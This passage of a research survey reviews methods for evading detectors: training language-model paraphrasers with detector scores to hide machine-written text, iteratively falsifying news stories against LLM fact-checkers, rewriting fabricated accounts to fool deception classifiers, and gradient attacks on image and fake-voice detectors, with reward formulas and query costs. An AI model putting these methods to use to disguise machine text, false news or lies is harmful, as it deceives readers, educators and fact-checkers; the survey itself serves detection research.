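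The model trained against the word-probability detector lowered that detector's AUROC to 0.32, the lowest figure in the table, but it transferred badly to the other five detectors, whose median AUROC was 0.77. The model trained against the word-rank detector lowered its target's AUROC only to 0.61, yet the median for the other five was 0.58. Nicks and colleagues suggest that a detector that is hard to beat relies on features any accurate detector would use, so a model that learns to avoid those features evades other detectors too. A detector that is easy to beat may have a quirk that the model can exploit without becoming harder to detect in general.

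The evidence for this pattern is thin. It comes from five detectors and depends heavily on word probability, and they excluded DetectGPT as an outlier because it was easy to beat yet training against it transferred well to other detectors. The results on commercial detectors give the pattern some support. Training a model against Winston AI lowered Winston AI's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.20 but left the median across all the commercial detectors at 0.78, slightly higher than before training. However, Winston AI was barely better than guessing on Llama-2's text before training. Originality.ai was harder to beat, falling from 0.99 to 0.62, and the model trained against it did best against the commercial detectors as a group. Training against OpenAI's large classifier alone lowered Originality.ai's AUROC to 0.69, perhaps because both detectors use the same type of language model.

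In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) repeated the experiment with rewriting. They trained six copies of a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO, each on a single detector's score. They then tested every copy against all six detectors, using 300 news summaries that chatbots had paraphrased. Each copy got at least 92% of the summaries past the detector it had trained on.

Transfer between detectors varied from nearly complete to none. The copy trained on Originality.ai got an average of 95% of texts past the six detectors. The copy trained on OpenAI's classifier got 96% past that classifier, 2% past GPTZero and none past Originality.ai. Transfer was sometimes much stronger in one direction. The copy trained on GPTZero got 99% of texts past Sapling, while the copy trained on Sapling got 41% past GPTZero. Before any rewriting, GPTZero had missed 4%.

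These results only partly support the idea that training against a stronger detector produces a generator that is better at evading other detectors. David and Gervais found that Originality.ai kept an AUROC of 0.80 against the copy of the generator trained on its score, the highest of the six detectors, and that copy transferred best to the others. HelloSimpleAI, an open detector, fell to 0.09 against its own copy, which transferred poorly. But OpenAI's classifier kept an AUROC of 0.77, and its copy transferred worst of all. The final AUROC doesn't show whether a detector resisted training because it picks up something general about machine-written text or because its score gave the generator little useful guidance.

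Evading one detector can make text easier for another to catch. At its normal threshold, OpenAI's classifier missed all of the chatbots' summaries. After the copy trained on GPTZero rewrote them, the classifier missed only 19%, and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.98. The rewriting apparently removed traces that GPTZero relies on and added others that the older OpenAI classifier detects. A school that ran both detectors would have caught most of the rewritten texts, but it would also have had false positives from both.

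Some of the high evasion rates also depend on the threshold. Originality.ai missed 94% of the texts from the copy trained against it, but still scored a machine-written text higher than a human-written one 80% of the time. Its threshold was much too high for those texts. A lower one would have caught more of them but also flagged more human-written texts.

To see how much the detector's score contributes, David and Gervais trained another copy of the generator on the same abstracts without a detector. On average, 65% of its texts got past the detectors, but only 18% got past Originality.ai, compared with 94% for the copy trained with the score. Learning a different style was often enough to get past weaker detectors, but the score helped much more against the stronger one.

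### Combining two detectors in the reward

If the score of one detector teaches a narrow lesson, one remedy is to combine the scores of detectors that work differently. Ranganath and Ramesh trained a four-billion-parameter paraphraser on OpenAI's large classifier and Fast-DetectGPT together, with the reward

R(x, y) = α × (1 − p(y)) + β × sim(x, y), where p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y).

The original text is x and the paraphrase is y. The two detectors' estimates that y is machine-written are p₁ and p₂, and their weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The term sim measures how close the two texts are in meaning. A KL penalty also keeps the paraphraser close to its original version.

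Ranganath and Ramesh set α to ten times β, so evasion outweighs similarity. A paraphrase that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1 gains 0.8, while a drop in its similarity to the original from 0.97 to 0.90 loses it only 0.007. This arithmetic leaves out the program's rescaling of the evasion term during training. The generator is therefore penalized little for losing the last few points of similarity. Its paraphrases scored 0.32 on an automatic test of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other, compared with 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases.

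They tested the paraphraser on 14,656 machine-written texts, with one attempt per text, and set each detector's threshold on 15,310 human texts. They had not used two of the four detectors, Binoculars and MAGE, in the training.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | TPR at 1% FPR before | TPR at 1% FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's large classifier | 0.81 | 0.69 | 20.3% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 | 0.09 | 38.8% | 0.2% |
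| Binoculars (held out) | 0.71 | 0.06 | 36.7% | 0.2% |
| MAGE (held out) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 84.3% | 8.9% |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.43 | 45.0% | 2.4% |

Repeating the test with two other random seeds gave almost identical averages. The attack transfers to detectors not used in training, and most completely to Binoculars, which, like Fast-DetectGPT, relies on word probabilities.

No single detector in the table is close to guessing, even though the average AUROC is 0.43. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT rank the paraphrases as more human than human writing more than 90% of the time. The texts' perplexity under GPT-2 rose from 27 to 149, so the generator seems to have overshot, producing text less predictable than people usually write. A detector that also flagged suspiciously human scores could catch much of it. Wang and colleagues allow for this by measuring how far an AUROC lies from 0.5 in either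 direction, so 0.06 counts as strong separation.

The detectors were also weak before any attack. OpenAI's classifier was trained on GPT-2 output, and Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on small, old language models. Each of these three caught fewer than 40% of the unaltered texts. Only MAGE was reliable on unaltered text, and it also held up best under attack. They tested no commercial detector. Ordinary paraphrasing, without feedback from a detector, cut the average TPR from 45% to 28%, so part of the fall comes from rewriting alone.

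Wang and colleagues later ran the paraphraser against other detectors. RADAR (text, 2023), which was trained alongside a paraphraser, flagged 72% of the original texts and 99% of the rewritten ones. The rewriting that left Binoculars nearly unable to detect the texts made them easier for RADAR to catch. Against MAGE, the outcome depended on the threshold. At MAGE's standard setting, 2% of the rewritten texts got through, but at a false positive rate of 1%, 79% did.

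The choice of detector for the reward therefore strongly affects which detectors the generator can evade. Wang and colleagues trained one generator on MAGE's score and another on RADAR's (text, 2023). On the same collection, the first got 86% of texts past MAGE and 65% past RADAR, while the second got 19% past MAGE and 95% past RADAR. The two generators had also trained on different texts, but a further comparison on two collections showed the same pattern, which suggests that the detector caused the difference.

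Their generators also show what a fixed weight on meaning can't do. In a series of trial runs, they gave similarity a larger and larger fixed share of the reward. Between two of the runs, the share of texts that evaded MAGE fell from 77% to 35%, yet similarity barely moved, from 0.834 to 0.837. So a developer who picks a weight doesn't know in advance how much meaning it will protect. Wang and colleagues let the weight change during training. It rises whenever the average similarity is below the required level and falls whenever it is above:

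λ ← max(0, λ − η(s − τ)).

Here λ is the current weight on preserving meaning, s is the average similarity of the latest rewrites, τ is the required similarity, and η is the step size. If the rewrites drift in meaning and s falls below τ, λ grows until similarity recovers, and training can then return to improving evasion.

This method hit its target similarity at each of the three levels tested. The generator's average evasion reward, which is 1 minus the detector's estimate, was 0.87 when the required similarity was 0.80, but fell to 0.71 at 0.85 and to 0.02 at 0.90. The attack almost stopped working when the generator had to stay a little closer to the original. However, the similarity measure compares texts word by word, so it penalizes new phrasing as well as new meaning. A measure that penalized only new meaning might leave more room for evasion.

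### Searching for each text separately

*Adversarial Paraphrasing* runs a new search for each text. An ordinary language model paraphrases the text one word at a time. At each step it proposes up to 50 candidates for the next word, and a detector scores the paraphrase so far with each candidate added. The program keeps the candidate that the detector scores as most human.

Paraphrasing guided by OpenAI's large classifier lowered the TPR of eight detectors at an FPR of 1% by an average of 88% of its original value, compared with 30% for ordinary paraphrasing. The guided attack cut the share of texts that Fast-DetectGPT caught from 32% to 0.3%. For RADAR (text, 2023), ordinary paraphrasing raised the TPR from 12% to 14%, while guided paraphrasing lowered it to 4%. Two of the eight detectors look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a language model's operator hides in its choice of words.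 They caught nearly every text before the guided attack and 13% and 29% afterwards. The guide does not check for watermarks, but replacing words for any reason removes much of the pattern.

Later comparisons used a much weaker version of this search. Ranganath and Ramesh, and Wang and colleagues, had a model write four complete paraphrases of each text and used a detector to pick one. In Ranganath and Ramesh's test, this left an average TPR of 22%, against 2.4% for their trained paraphraser. That gap probably overstates the advantage of training over search, because picking from four finished texts explores far less than choosing among dozens of words at every step. MAGE caught 67% of the best-of-four texts and 9% of the trained paraphraser's. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, which used the same classifier as the guide and a different sample from the same collection, MAGE caught 14% of the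 word-by-word texts, not far above the trained paraphraser's result.

A system can also combine search and training. David and Gervais's system writes eight versions of each passage and keeps the one with the lowest detector score, so both methods probably contribute to its success rates. Search may add little to a well-trained generator. In a small trial, Ranganath and Ramesh raised the number of candidates from one to eight, and the average evasion rate rose from 99.7% to 100%.

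### How many queries each method needs

The methods differ in when and how often they query a detector. Nicks and colleagues found that fewer than 10,000 queries were enough to train a model that evaded OpenAI's large classifier, and that this many queries to a commercial detector typically cost less than $150. Meng and colleagues needed 2,000 queries, which cost about $10 with Sapling. Ranganath and Ramesh used far more. They made three passes over 10,000 texts and generated eight paraphrases of each text per pass, for a total of 240,000 paraphrases, and two detectors scored each one. This was practical because both detectors ran on the researchers' own computers.

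Word-by-word search has to query the detector anew for each text. The texts in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* averaged about 175 word pieces, and the search tries up to 50 candidates for each piece, so a text of that length can take up to about 8,750 detector calls. The number is usually lower because the program drops very unlikely words.

| Method | Queries before use | Queries for each new text |
|---|---|---|
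| Fine-tuning on ranked pairs | Under 10,000 | None |
| Training a stand-in, then using its gradient | About 2,000 | None |
| GRPO with two detectors | About 480,000 | None |
| Best of four paraphrases | None | 4 |
| Word-by-word search | None | Up to about 8,750 |

At that upper limit, word-by-word search would use as many queries by its second text as Nicks and colleagues needed for their whole training run. Choosing among four paraphrases would reach that total only after 2,500 texts. A student with one essay therefore has little reason to train a generator, but someone who wants to disguise thousands of articles would soon save as many queries as the training used.

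A detector company could notice a search by looking for many near-copies of one text sent in quick succession. Training queries can be harder to notice, because they can be thousands of unrelated texts and they end before the generator produces anything for real use. David and Gervais ran into rate limits, inconsistent response formats and outages at commercial detectors, but Nicks and colleagues doubt that a company can stop an adversary from collecting enough scores.

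An adversary may not need to query the target. An open classifier guided the word-by-word search, and Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphraser never queried Binoculars or MAGE. Nicks and colleagues also reduced the need for tailored data. They trained a chat model on general instructions, using ChatGPT's answers and scores from OpenAI's large classifier, without collecting essays for training. The classifier's AUROC on the model's essays was 0.43, compared with 0.83 without this training and 0.26 for a model trained on essays.

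Developers who test their own detector pay no query fees and can read its weights, so they are mainly limited by computing time. David and Gervais needed two hours on eight high-end processors for each of their six models. Meng and colleagues trained their much smaller generator in under 50 minutes.

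## Rewriting false stories in response to the detector's objections

A score indicates how suspicious a text looks, but not which part makes it suspicious. A detector built on a language model can also write out its reasons, which a generator can use to revise the text. Ma and colleagues adopted written feedback in RADAR (news, 2026) because a single number offers little guidance. *GEPA* (2025) argues that, in general, language models often learn more from language than from scores, since training on scores with methods such as GRPO often takes thousands of attempts. Its evidence comes from tasks such as competition mathematics, so it doesn't establish how much written reasons help against a detector.

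Researchers have tried written feedback mainly on false news. A generator of false news usually changes a few facts and keeps the rest close to real journalism, whereas the paraphrasers in the previous section reworded a text without changing its meaning.

### Falsifying a true story, round by round

In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) began by testing language models on claims from two fact-checking websites. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on old claims from Snopes, probably because it had seen them in training. It did worse on claims newer than its training data, but recovered once it could read Google results, which may include the fact-checkers' own verdicts. On PolitiFact, false claims became easier to spot every year, even without a search, because recent ones were more sensational. Neither set of claims was a good test of whether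 a detector can check a new claim against evidence.

Chen and colleagues therefore made their own false stories. They took 431 short reports that NBC News published in early March 2024, after the models' training data ended, and had GPT-4o falsify each one in a loop:

1. The generator writes eight versions of the story with believable factual errors.
2. A filter, also GPT-4o, compares each version with the true story ten times. The program keeps a version only if at least nine of the ten comparisons find a contradiction, and only if most of the original wording survives.
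3. The detector rates the remaining versions from 1 to 10 for plausibility, and the program keeps the highest.
4. The detector retrieves related reports from an archive of 811,000 news articles and writes down its reasons for doubting the winning version. The generator uses those reasons in the next round.

After six rounds, Chen and colleagues read all 431 pairs and threw out 29, about 7%, in which the rewrite didn't contradict the original. About the same share failed in the first round, so the generator wasn't fooling the detector by making its stories more truthful over time. People who could use Google classified 99% of a sample of 100 final stories correctly.

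One of the true stories reported a low turnout in Iran's parliamentary election, the first since mass protests over the country's headscarf laws. The generator first moved the election to Saudi Arabia. The detector flagged that Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament and rated the story 2.06. By the third round, the generator had moved the story back to Iran but changed the cause of the protests to fuel prices. The detector flagged that the retrieved reports consistently gave a different cause, and the rating rose only to 3.52. In the fifth round, the generator linked the protests to local council policies and the collapse of a building, and moved the election from Friday to Saturday. This version got 9.17, close to the average of 9.3 for true stories.

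The detector had caught both errors. It noted in its written reasons that other sources put the election on Friday and didn't give this cause for the protests, but its rating barely dropped. The rating and the reasons come from separate calls to GPT-4o, so a sound objection doesn't necessarily lower the rating. A developer who read only the ratings would have wrongly concluded that the detector had failed to find the evidence.

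### How far detection fell

Chen and colleagues tested five language models as detectors, first without evidence, then with articles from the archive, then with Google results. They removed NBC's own stories from both sources. Each cell gives the AUROC on stories from the first and last rounds.

| Detector | No evidence | News archive | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.82 → 0.65 | 0.93 → 0.86 |
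| Llama 3.1 | 0.61 → 0.54 | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.93 → 0.87 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.83 → 0.74 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.57 → 0.51 | 0.76 → 0.62 | 0.84 → 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.58 | 0.78 → 0.69 |

GPT-4o with the archive, the detector that the generator had worked against, fell the most, by 0.175. The other four models fell by between 0.12 and 0.14 with the same archive, although the generator never received their objections, so most of what it learned transferred to them.

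To see how much the written reasons contributed, Chen and colleagues ran the loop without them, so that the program only picked the most plausible version each time. After two rounds, GPT-4o's AUROC with the archive was 0.82, versus 0.77 when the generator also received the reasons. Between the first and second rounds, the AUROC fell by 0.041 without the reasons and by 0.055 with them, so selection alone produced most of the drop.

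The quality of the reasons mattered more over a longer run. After six rounds, the AUROC was 0.71 when the detector wrote its objections without retrieving articles and 0.65 when it retrieved them. Retrieval made the detector's objections more useful to the generator. However, Chen and colleagues ran the version without reasons for only two rounds, so selection alone might have caught up with more rounds.

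### Instructions that evolve through debate

In that loop, each story starts from scratch. In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) instead improve the generator's instructions, without changing the language models' weights.

Tian and colleagues built a generator that rewrites false stories to be more convincing. The detector is a debate in which three debaters argue that the story is true and three that it is false. They make opening statements, question and rebut each other, and give closing statements, and then a judge gives a verdict. A language model reads the transcript and writes a critique of how well the story held up and which flaws the debate exposed. Another model turns this critique into advice, and a third edits the generator's instructions accordingly. The researchers compare the critique to the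 loss in ordinary training and the advice to the gradient.

They then tested five other detectors on the rewritten stories, using Weibo21 (Chinese social media posts) and GossipCop (English celebrity news). The table shows the F1 score for false stories before and after rewriting.

| Detector | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 → 0.11 | 0.34 → 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.14 |
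| ENDEF | 0.71 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| ARG | 0.76 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.57 |
| ARG-D | 0.75 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.50 |

On average, the scores fell by 53% of their original value in Chinese and 34% in English. The two general-purpose language models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, lost between 65% and 85%, while ENDEF, a small model trained for the task, lost 4% on GossipCop. Tian and colleagues conclude that language models are especially vulnerable to false news from other language models. But DeepSeek V3 also wrote the rewritten stories, and GPT-4o mini also ran the debates and edited the instructions, so the generator may simply have been tuned to these two models. A second round of rewriting lowered ARG's scores further, to 0.52 and 0.50.

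People's F1 score for false stories also fell, from 0.62 to 0.21 on GossipCop and from 0.71 to 0.51 on Weibo21, in tests that mixed 100 rewritten false stories with 100 real ones. The evaluators judged that 98% of the rewritten stories kept their original meaning.

When the detector misses a story, the program adds a description of the generator's strategy to the instructions of the debaters that argue stories are false. This raised the share of rewritten stories that the detector caught from 17% to 22% on Weibo21 and from 45% to 53% on GossipCop. The test contained only false stories, though, so a detector that had become more likely to call any story false would have improved in the same way.

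### Machine style and false content

In the example that Tian and colleagues print, a gossip story about a celebrity couple, the rewrite barely changes the facts. It tones down the emotional language, uses more formal words and adds qualifiers such as "reportedly". If that is enough to evade a detector, the detector was relying partly on tone. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes earlier work in which restyling false news to read like a reputable outlet cut the F1 scores of leading detectors by up to 38%.

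A deeper problem is that a language model writes in much the same style whether its sentences are true or false (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019, *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*). People tend to write differently when they lie, so a detector can use style to help spot their lies. With machine-written text, a detector can use style to identify the model's writing, but not to distinguish lies from honest text when both come from the same model.

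In one test, the news generator Grover added one sentence to each of a set of CNN articles, answering a question about the story. Annotators checked whether the answers were true. True answers represented a responsible journalist using a writing assistant, and false ones represented a propagandist using the same assistant. A detector built from Grover and trained on examples of both was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Part of its success came from length, because false answers tended to be longer. On false answers of up to ten words, its accuracy was 62%.

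In a second test, Schuster and colleagues inverted statements in New York Times articles by adding or deleting words such as "not". The detector's accuracy was 53% with two statements changed per article and 65% with ten. These figures may slightly understate the detector's ability, because the added negation had changed the meaning of only 60% of the altered articles that human readers had accepted.

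The detector could notice a single sentence. It identified whether a machine had written part of an article with 95% accuracy, even when only about 1% of the text was machine-written. That test used a different generator, so Grover's answers to the CNN questions are a fairer comparison. The detector distinguished those from human answers with 83% accuracy, 12 points better than it distinguished true from false.

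Confusing machine-written text with false text also harms honest writers. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that false-news detectors did much worse on true stories after ChatGPT had paraphrased them, often classifying them as fake. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) finds the same confusion in studies of human readers, most of which ask only whether a text is real or fake, a question with no right answer when a machine has paraphrased a true story.

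Some newer results seem to contradict Schuster and colleagues. In *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) separated true from false stories with 93.7% accuracy in a collection written entirely by GPT-3.5. They prompt a language model to turn each story into fake news and record the probability it assigns to each of the story's original words. Words from false stories tend to get higher probabilities. Even RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, reached 89.7% on the same collection.

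The way the collection was made probably explains much of this. According to Chen and colleagues, its makers had GPT-3.5 rephrase the true stories but rewrite the false ones more freely. A classifier could learn to tell the two procedures apart without learning anything about truth. In Schuster and colleagues' test with CNN articles, the same procedure produced both kinds of answer. GPT-4o's results without evidence fit this explanation, with an AUROC of 0.82 on the GPT-3.5 collection but 0.59 on Chen and colleagues' first-round stories, which altered a few details of real reports. So style can reveal a false story if its author works differently from honest writers, but a generator that starts from true stories removes much of the difference.

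### What retrieved evidence changes

Schuster and colleagues gave one volunteer the same task as their detector, using the CNN articles and the added answers. The volunteer's F1 score was 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could consult outside sources, scored 0.84. With one person in each condition and about 100 examples, the comparison gives only a rough estimate of how much outside evidence helps.

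GPT-4o's AUROC on the final stories from Chen and colleagues' loop was 0.49 without evidence, 0.65 with the archive and 0.86 with Google results. Having GPT-4o reason step by step before scoring raised its AUROC by only about 0.015 with Google results, and didn't help without them.

Evidence also helps GPT-4o recognize true stories. Without it, the model rated some NBC reports as low as 3.3 because the events were new and sounded odd. One report described the White House responding to a post about inflation from a *Sesame Street* character's account. With the archive, the average rating of true stories rose from 7.8 to 9.3. False stories generally got higher ratings too, presumably because most of a lightly falsified report is still true and the retrieved articles confirm it.

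But the figure for Google probably overstates how well the detector works. Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues used Google only for the final tests, so the generator never learned from objections based on it. A generator that did might push the AUROC below 0.86.

Retrieval also works only if somebody has reported on the detail that the generator changed. Ma and colleagues sorted stories by how much wording they shared with the closest retrieved article. For stories with little overlap, the detector's AUROC was 0.61 with or without the evidence. For the others, evidence raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.11. When no source mentions an invented detail, the detector can judge it only by its plausibility, which is what the generator has been selected for. In the Iranian story, the generator did this by replacing a well-documented cause with an obscure one.

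### Made-up stories about one's own life

Most of what people say about their own lives can't be checked against records. Psychologists who study lying therefore look for differences in language between true and false accounts, such as the amount of detail, and have trained classifiers to do the same.

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 243 true accounts of recent events and 262 fabricated ones. The writers of the fabricated accounts had seen only a short summary of somebody else's experience. A language model rewrote these accounts to sound truthful. The detectors were people, a fine-tuned language model and a simpler classifier that counts words and short phrases.

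People who judged whether a story was true did no better than chance, even on the original stories. Those who rated only how detailed it was did slightly better, rating true stories 0.30 standard deviations higher on average. Rewriting the fabricated stories to sound truthful to people removed most of that advantage. At most, it lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 78% to 71%, and the simpler classifier's accuracy stayed at about 64%.

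In a second experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the rewriting model a description of the judge. One version explained that people would look for detail. The other described the simpler classifier, including the words it relied on most and its current estimate for the story. The table compares the results with those for the original stories.

| Fabricated stories | People's rating gap | Classifier's accuracy |
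|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 64% |
| Rewritten to fool people | −0.04 | 63% |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

Each rewrite fooled the judge it was aimed at but had almost no effect on the other. The model needed only a short description and one attempt per story, without feedback, whereas the generators in the previous section needed thousands of scores. However, the classifier was weak, and Kleinberg and colleagues didn't repeat the targeted attack on the stronger one. A separate group of readers found that the rewrites fitted the original summaries about as well as the unaltered fabrications did.

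Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, showed attackers the detector's verdict and confidence after each attempt to fool it. They trained a new classifier on the same collection. It was 78% accurate, and they chose statements that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. People and the language model Llama 3.3 then had up to ten attempts to reverse the verdict on a statement without changing its meaning.

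Llama 3.3 got 90.6% of the false stories past the detector as true, compared with 52.7% for people. The model also needed fewer attempts to reach its best result, averaging 2.4 against 4.2 for people. For these figures, Pfründer and colleagues excluded the 70 human rewrites that readers rated least faithful to the original story, but they excluded none of the model's rewrites for that reason.

Part of the model's success came simply from rewording the lies. When Llama 3.3 was asked only to paraphrase them, with no mention of deception, 35.4% passed on the first attempt, compared with 53.8% when it was told to make them sound truthful. Someone who has a chatbot tidy up a false statement may therefore get it past such a classifier without meaning to.

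The results reversed when the task was to make a true statement sound like a lie. People succeeded 52.2% of the time and Llama 3.3 only 4.2%. Pfründer and colleagues compared the wording before and after rewriting and found that people added sensory and contextual detail to sound truthful and removed it to sound deceptive, while Llama 3.3 added it in both cases. The researchers suggest that training the model to be helpful and honest may have left it without a usable understanding of how liars write, but they tested only one classifier and gave the model no examples.

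After the model's attack, the classifier caught only 9% of the lies at its normal threshold, but its AUROC was 0.77, so a stricter threshold would have caught more. After the human attack, the AUROC was 0.59 because people had moved the scores of lies and truths in opposite directions. A developer who tested the classifier with Llama 3.3 alone would have learned how easily it misses lies, but not how easily rewording a true statement can make the classifier label it a lie.

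## Probing detectors of images, speech, malicious software and hidden computing

Text generators have to choose whole words, which blocks the detector's gradient, so most learn from scores or written objections instead. Images and sound recordings consist of numbers that a program can change by tiny amounts, so it can follow the gradient directly. Malicious software is harder to alter because the disguised program still has to work.

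### One step along the gradient

The standard method for images is projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used in their adversarial training. Each step is

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

Here δ is the change to the image so far, and ∇L is the gradient of the detector's loss, which has one slope per pixel. The formula uses only the sign of each slope, so all pixels move by the same step α, some brighter and some darker. The clip function pulls back any pixel that has moved more than the limit ε from its original value.

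In a made-up example, a detector gives a synthetic image a raw score of 2.2, or a 0.90 probability that it is synthetic. Three of the pixels have a brightness of 120, 64 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. Brightening the first by one level would raise the raw score by 0.05, brightening the second would lower it by 0.02, and brightening the third would raise it by 0.01. The attacker wants a lower score, so with a step of 6 levels the pixels become 114, 70 and 194. The raw score falls by 6 × (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.48, and the probability falls to 0.85. A second step would take each pixel 12 levels from its original value. If the limit is 8, the program pulls them back to 112, 72 and 192.

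Those slopes are unrealistically steep, but a real image has far more numbers to change. A color image 256 pixels square has 196,608. If each has a slope of only 0.00001 per level, and the slopes stay constant, moving every number 8 levels in the right direction lowers the raw score by about 16. The probability then drops from 0.90 to about one in a million. Random noise of the same size does much less because its effects mostly cancel out.

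### The RAID image benchmark

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used this method to build a collection of altered images for testing detectors. *RAID* is unrelated to the benchmark of machine-written text with the same name. They started with 4,800 real images and 19,200 synthetic ones from four image generators, and averaged the losses of seven detectors to compute changes that would mislead all seven at once. They used three versions of the attack, each with limits of 8, 16 and 32 levels, and produced 216,000 altered images.

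Some of the detectors worked poorly even before the attack, and two, as published, ranked the unaltered images slightly worse than chance. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore retrained four of the seven on images from the same source, and three of these then reached an AUROC of at least 0.95.

With full access to the detector under attack and a limit of 16 levels, the researchers reduced the AUROC of all seven detectors to 0.05 or less, and five of them to zero. An AUROC of zero means that the detector scored every synthetic image as more likely to be real than every real one. These figures probably exaggerate what an evader could achieve, because the researchers also altered the real images to look synthetic, whereas an evader would alter only the synthetic ones.

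Whether the changes also misled other detectors depended mainly on how those detectors were built. Three of the seven use CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images. Two others are convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighborhoods of pixels, then combine the results. The table shows how much the AUROC of these five detectors fell, as a percentage of its original value, with a limit of 16 levels.

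| Changes computed against | CLIP 1 | CLIP 2 | CLIP 3 | Convolutional 1 | Convolutional 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP 1 | 100 | 92 | 95 | 4 | 6 |
| Convolutional 1 | 10 | 41 | 8 | 100 | 99 |
| All six other detectors | 87 | 94 | 98 | 87 | 74 |

Changes computed against one CLIP detector ruin the other two but hardly affect the convolutional ones. An attacker who doesn't know how the target works can overcome this limit by attacking several kinds of detector together, as the last row shows. The detector least affected by this combined attack, which judges an image in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, still lost 55% of its AUROC. Random noise of the same size lowered the seven detectors' AUROC by no more than 16% on average.

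Eddoubi and colleagues then tested the finished collection on nine detectors not used to make it. All nine performed worse, but most declined less than the original seven. The AUROCs of four simple classifiers fell from 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75. Performance on unaltered images was a poor guide to robustness. Among the five detectors by other research groups, the best performer on unaltered images fell from 0.93 to 0.34, while the next best fell only from 0.89 to 0.67.

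In a trial with 50 synthetic images, two commercial detectors also did worse after the images were altered. Sightengine's detection rate fell from 66% to zero, and Hive's fell from 60% to 44%. The sample is small, and both detectors missed more than a third of the unaltered images.

The changes may be visible, and Eddoubi and colleagues avoid calling them imperceptible. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered images averaged 0.85 at a limit of 8 levels and 0.63 at 16. The images were saved without lossy compression, which can weaken the attack. After ordinary JPEG compression, the images made with the 16-level limit reduced the CLIP detectors' AUROC by 45 to 67%, compared with 87 to 98% without JPEG compression. The attack kept most of its effect on the convolutional detectors.

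A developer can run a new detector on the collection in under an hour, whereas the attack took eight hours to compute. But the images were not made for that detector, so it may pass and still be vulnerable to an attack aimed directly at it, as Eddoubi and colleagues stress.

### Image detectors without a classifier

Some image detectors have no trained classifier for an attacker to target. They exploit the way many image generators work. Such a generator first produces a compressed description of a picture, and part of a network called an autoencoder then expands the description into pixels. The autoencoder can also compress a finished image and expand it again. An image that came from the same generator survives this round trip almost unchanged, while a photograph tends to lose more detail. The detector measures the reconstruction error

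error = d(x, D(E(x))),

where E compresses the image x, D expands it again, and d measures how different two images look. A low error suggests that the image is synthetic. Developers can cover a new generator by adding its autoencoder, without any training.

However, the autoencoder is a neural network with a gradient, and anyone can download it for many generators. Demchenko and colleagues developed two attacks on it. One alters the image so that its compressed description moves as far as possible from the original, and the other directly increases the reconstruction error. Neither attack requires querying the detector. With changes of just 3 or 4 levels, the AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below for all three detectors in the test.

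The attacks also worked when the detector used a different autoencoder from the one the attacker had targeted. All the detectors look for a low reconstruction error, so raising that error misleads all of them. Blurring or compressing the altered images restored little of the detectors' lost performance. The evidence comes from only 300 synthetic and 100 real images, and the researchers did not test whether the same images would evade a trained classifier.

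One of the three detectors has an optional second check that measures how well the image generator can clean up a noisy version of the compressed description. This check got better at spotting the altered images as the changes grew, because larger changes pushed the images further from anything the generator would normally produce. The changes hid one trace of the machine but created another, as happened with some of the rewritten texts. Adding the check recovered a good part of the loss under the first attack but much less under the second.

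### Voices tuned against stand-in detectors

In speech, the organizers of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for detectors of fake voices, built a search for evasions into the making of their test. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe how they divided recordings of people reading aloud into three parts:

1. One group of contributors used the first part to build speech synthesizers, and the organizers trained stand-in detectors on the results.
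2. A second group cloned voices from the second part, checked how well the clones fooled the stand-ins, and adjusted their synthesizers accordingly.
3. The second group then used the adjusted synthesizers to clone the voices in the third part, and the organizers tested the challengers' detectors on those.

The contributors therefore never queried the detectors that were later tested on their fake voices. The final test contained about 139,000 genuine recordings and 542,000 fake ones, many of them compressed as they would be on a phone line or a website.

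Seven of the 16 kinds of fake voice in the test also went through an adversarial filter. One filter, from *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023), targets detectors. The attacker optimizes a small set of numbers once for each synthesizer, and the resulting filter works on recordings of any content and length, so it is closer to a trained generator than to the image attacks above, which start afresh for every image. It increased detectors' error rates about tenfold, even when the attacker could not inspect the detector. The other filter, from *Malacopula* (2024), targets the separate systems that verify a speaker's identity. It made cloned voices more likely to pass those checks but lowered the quality of the speech, and detectors of fake voices could still catch it under controlled conditions.

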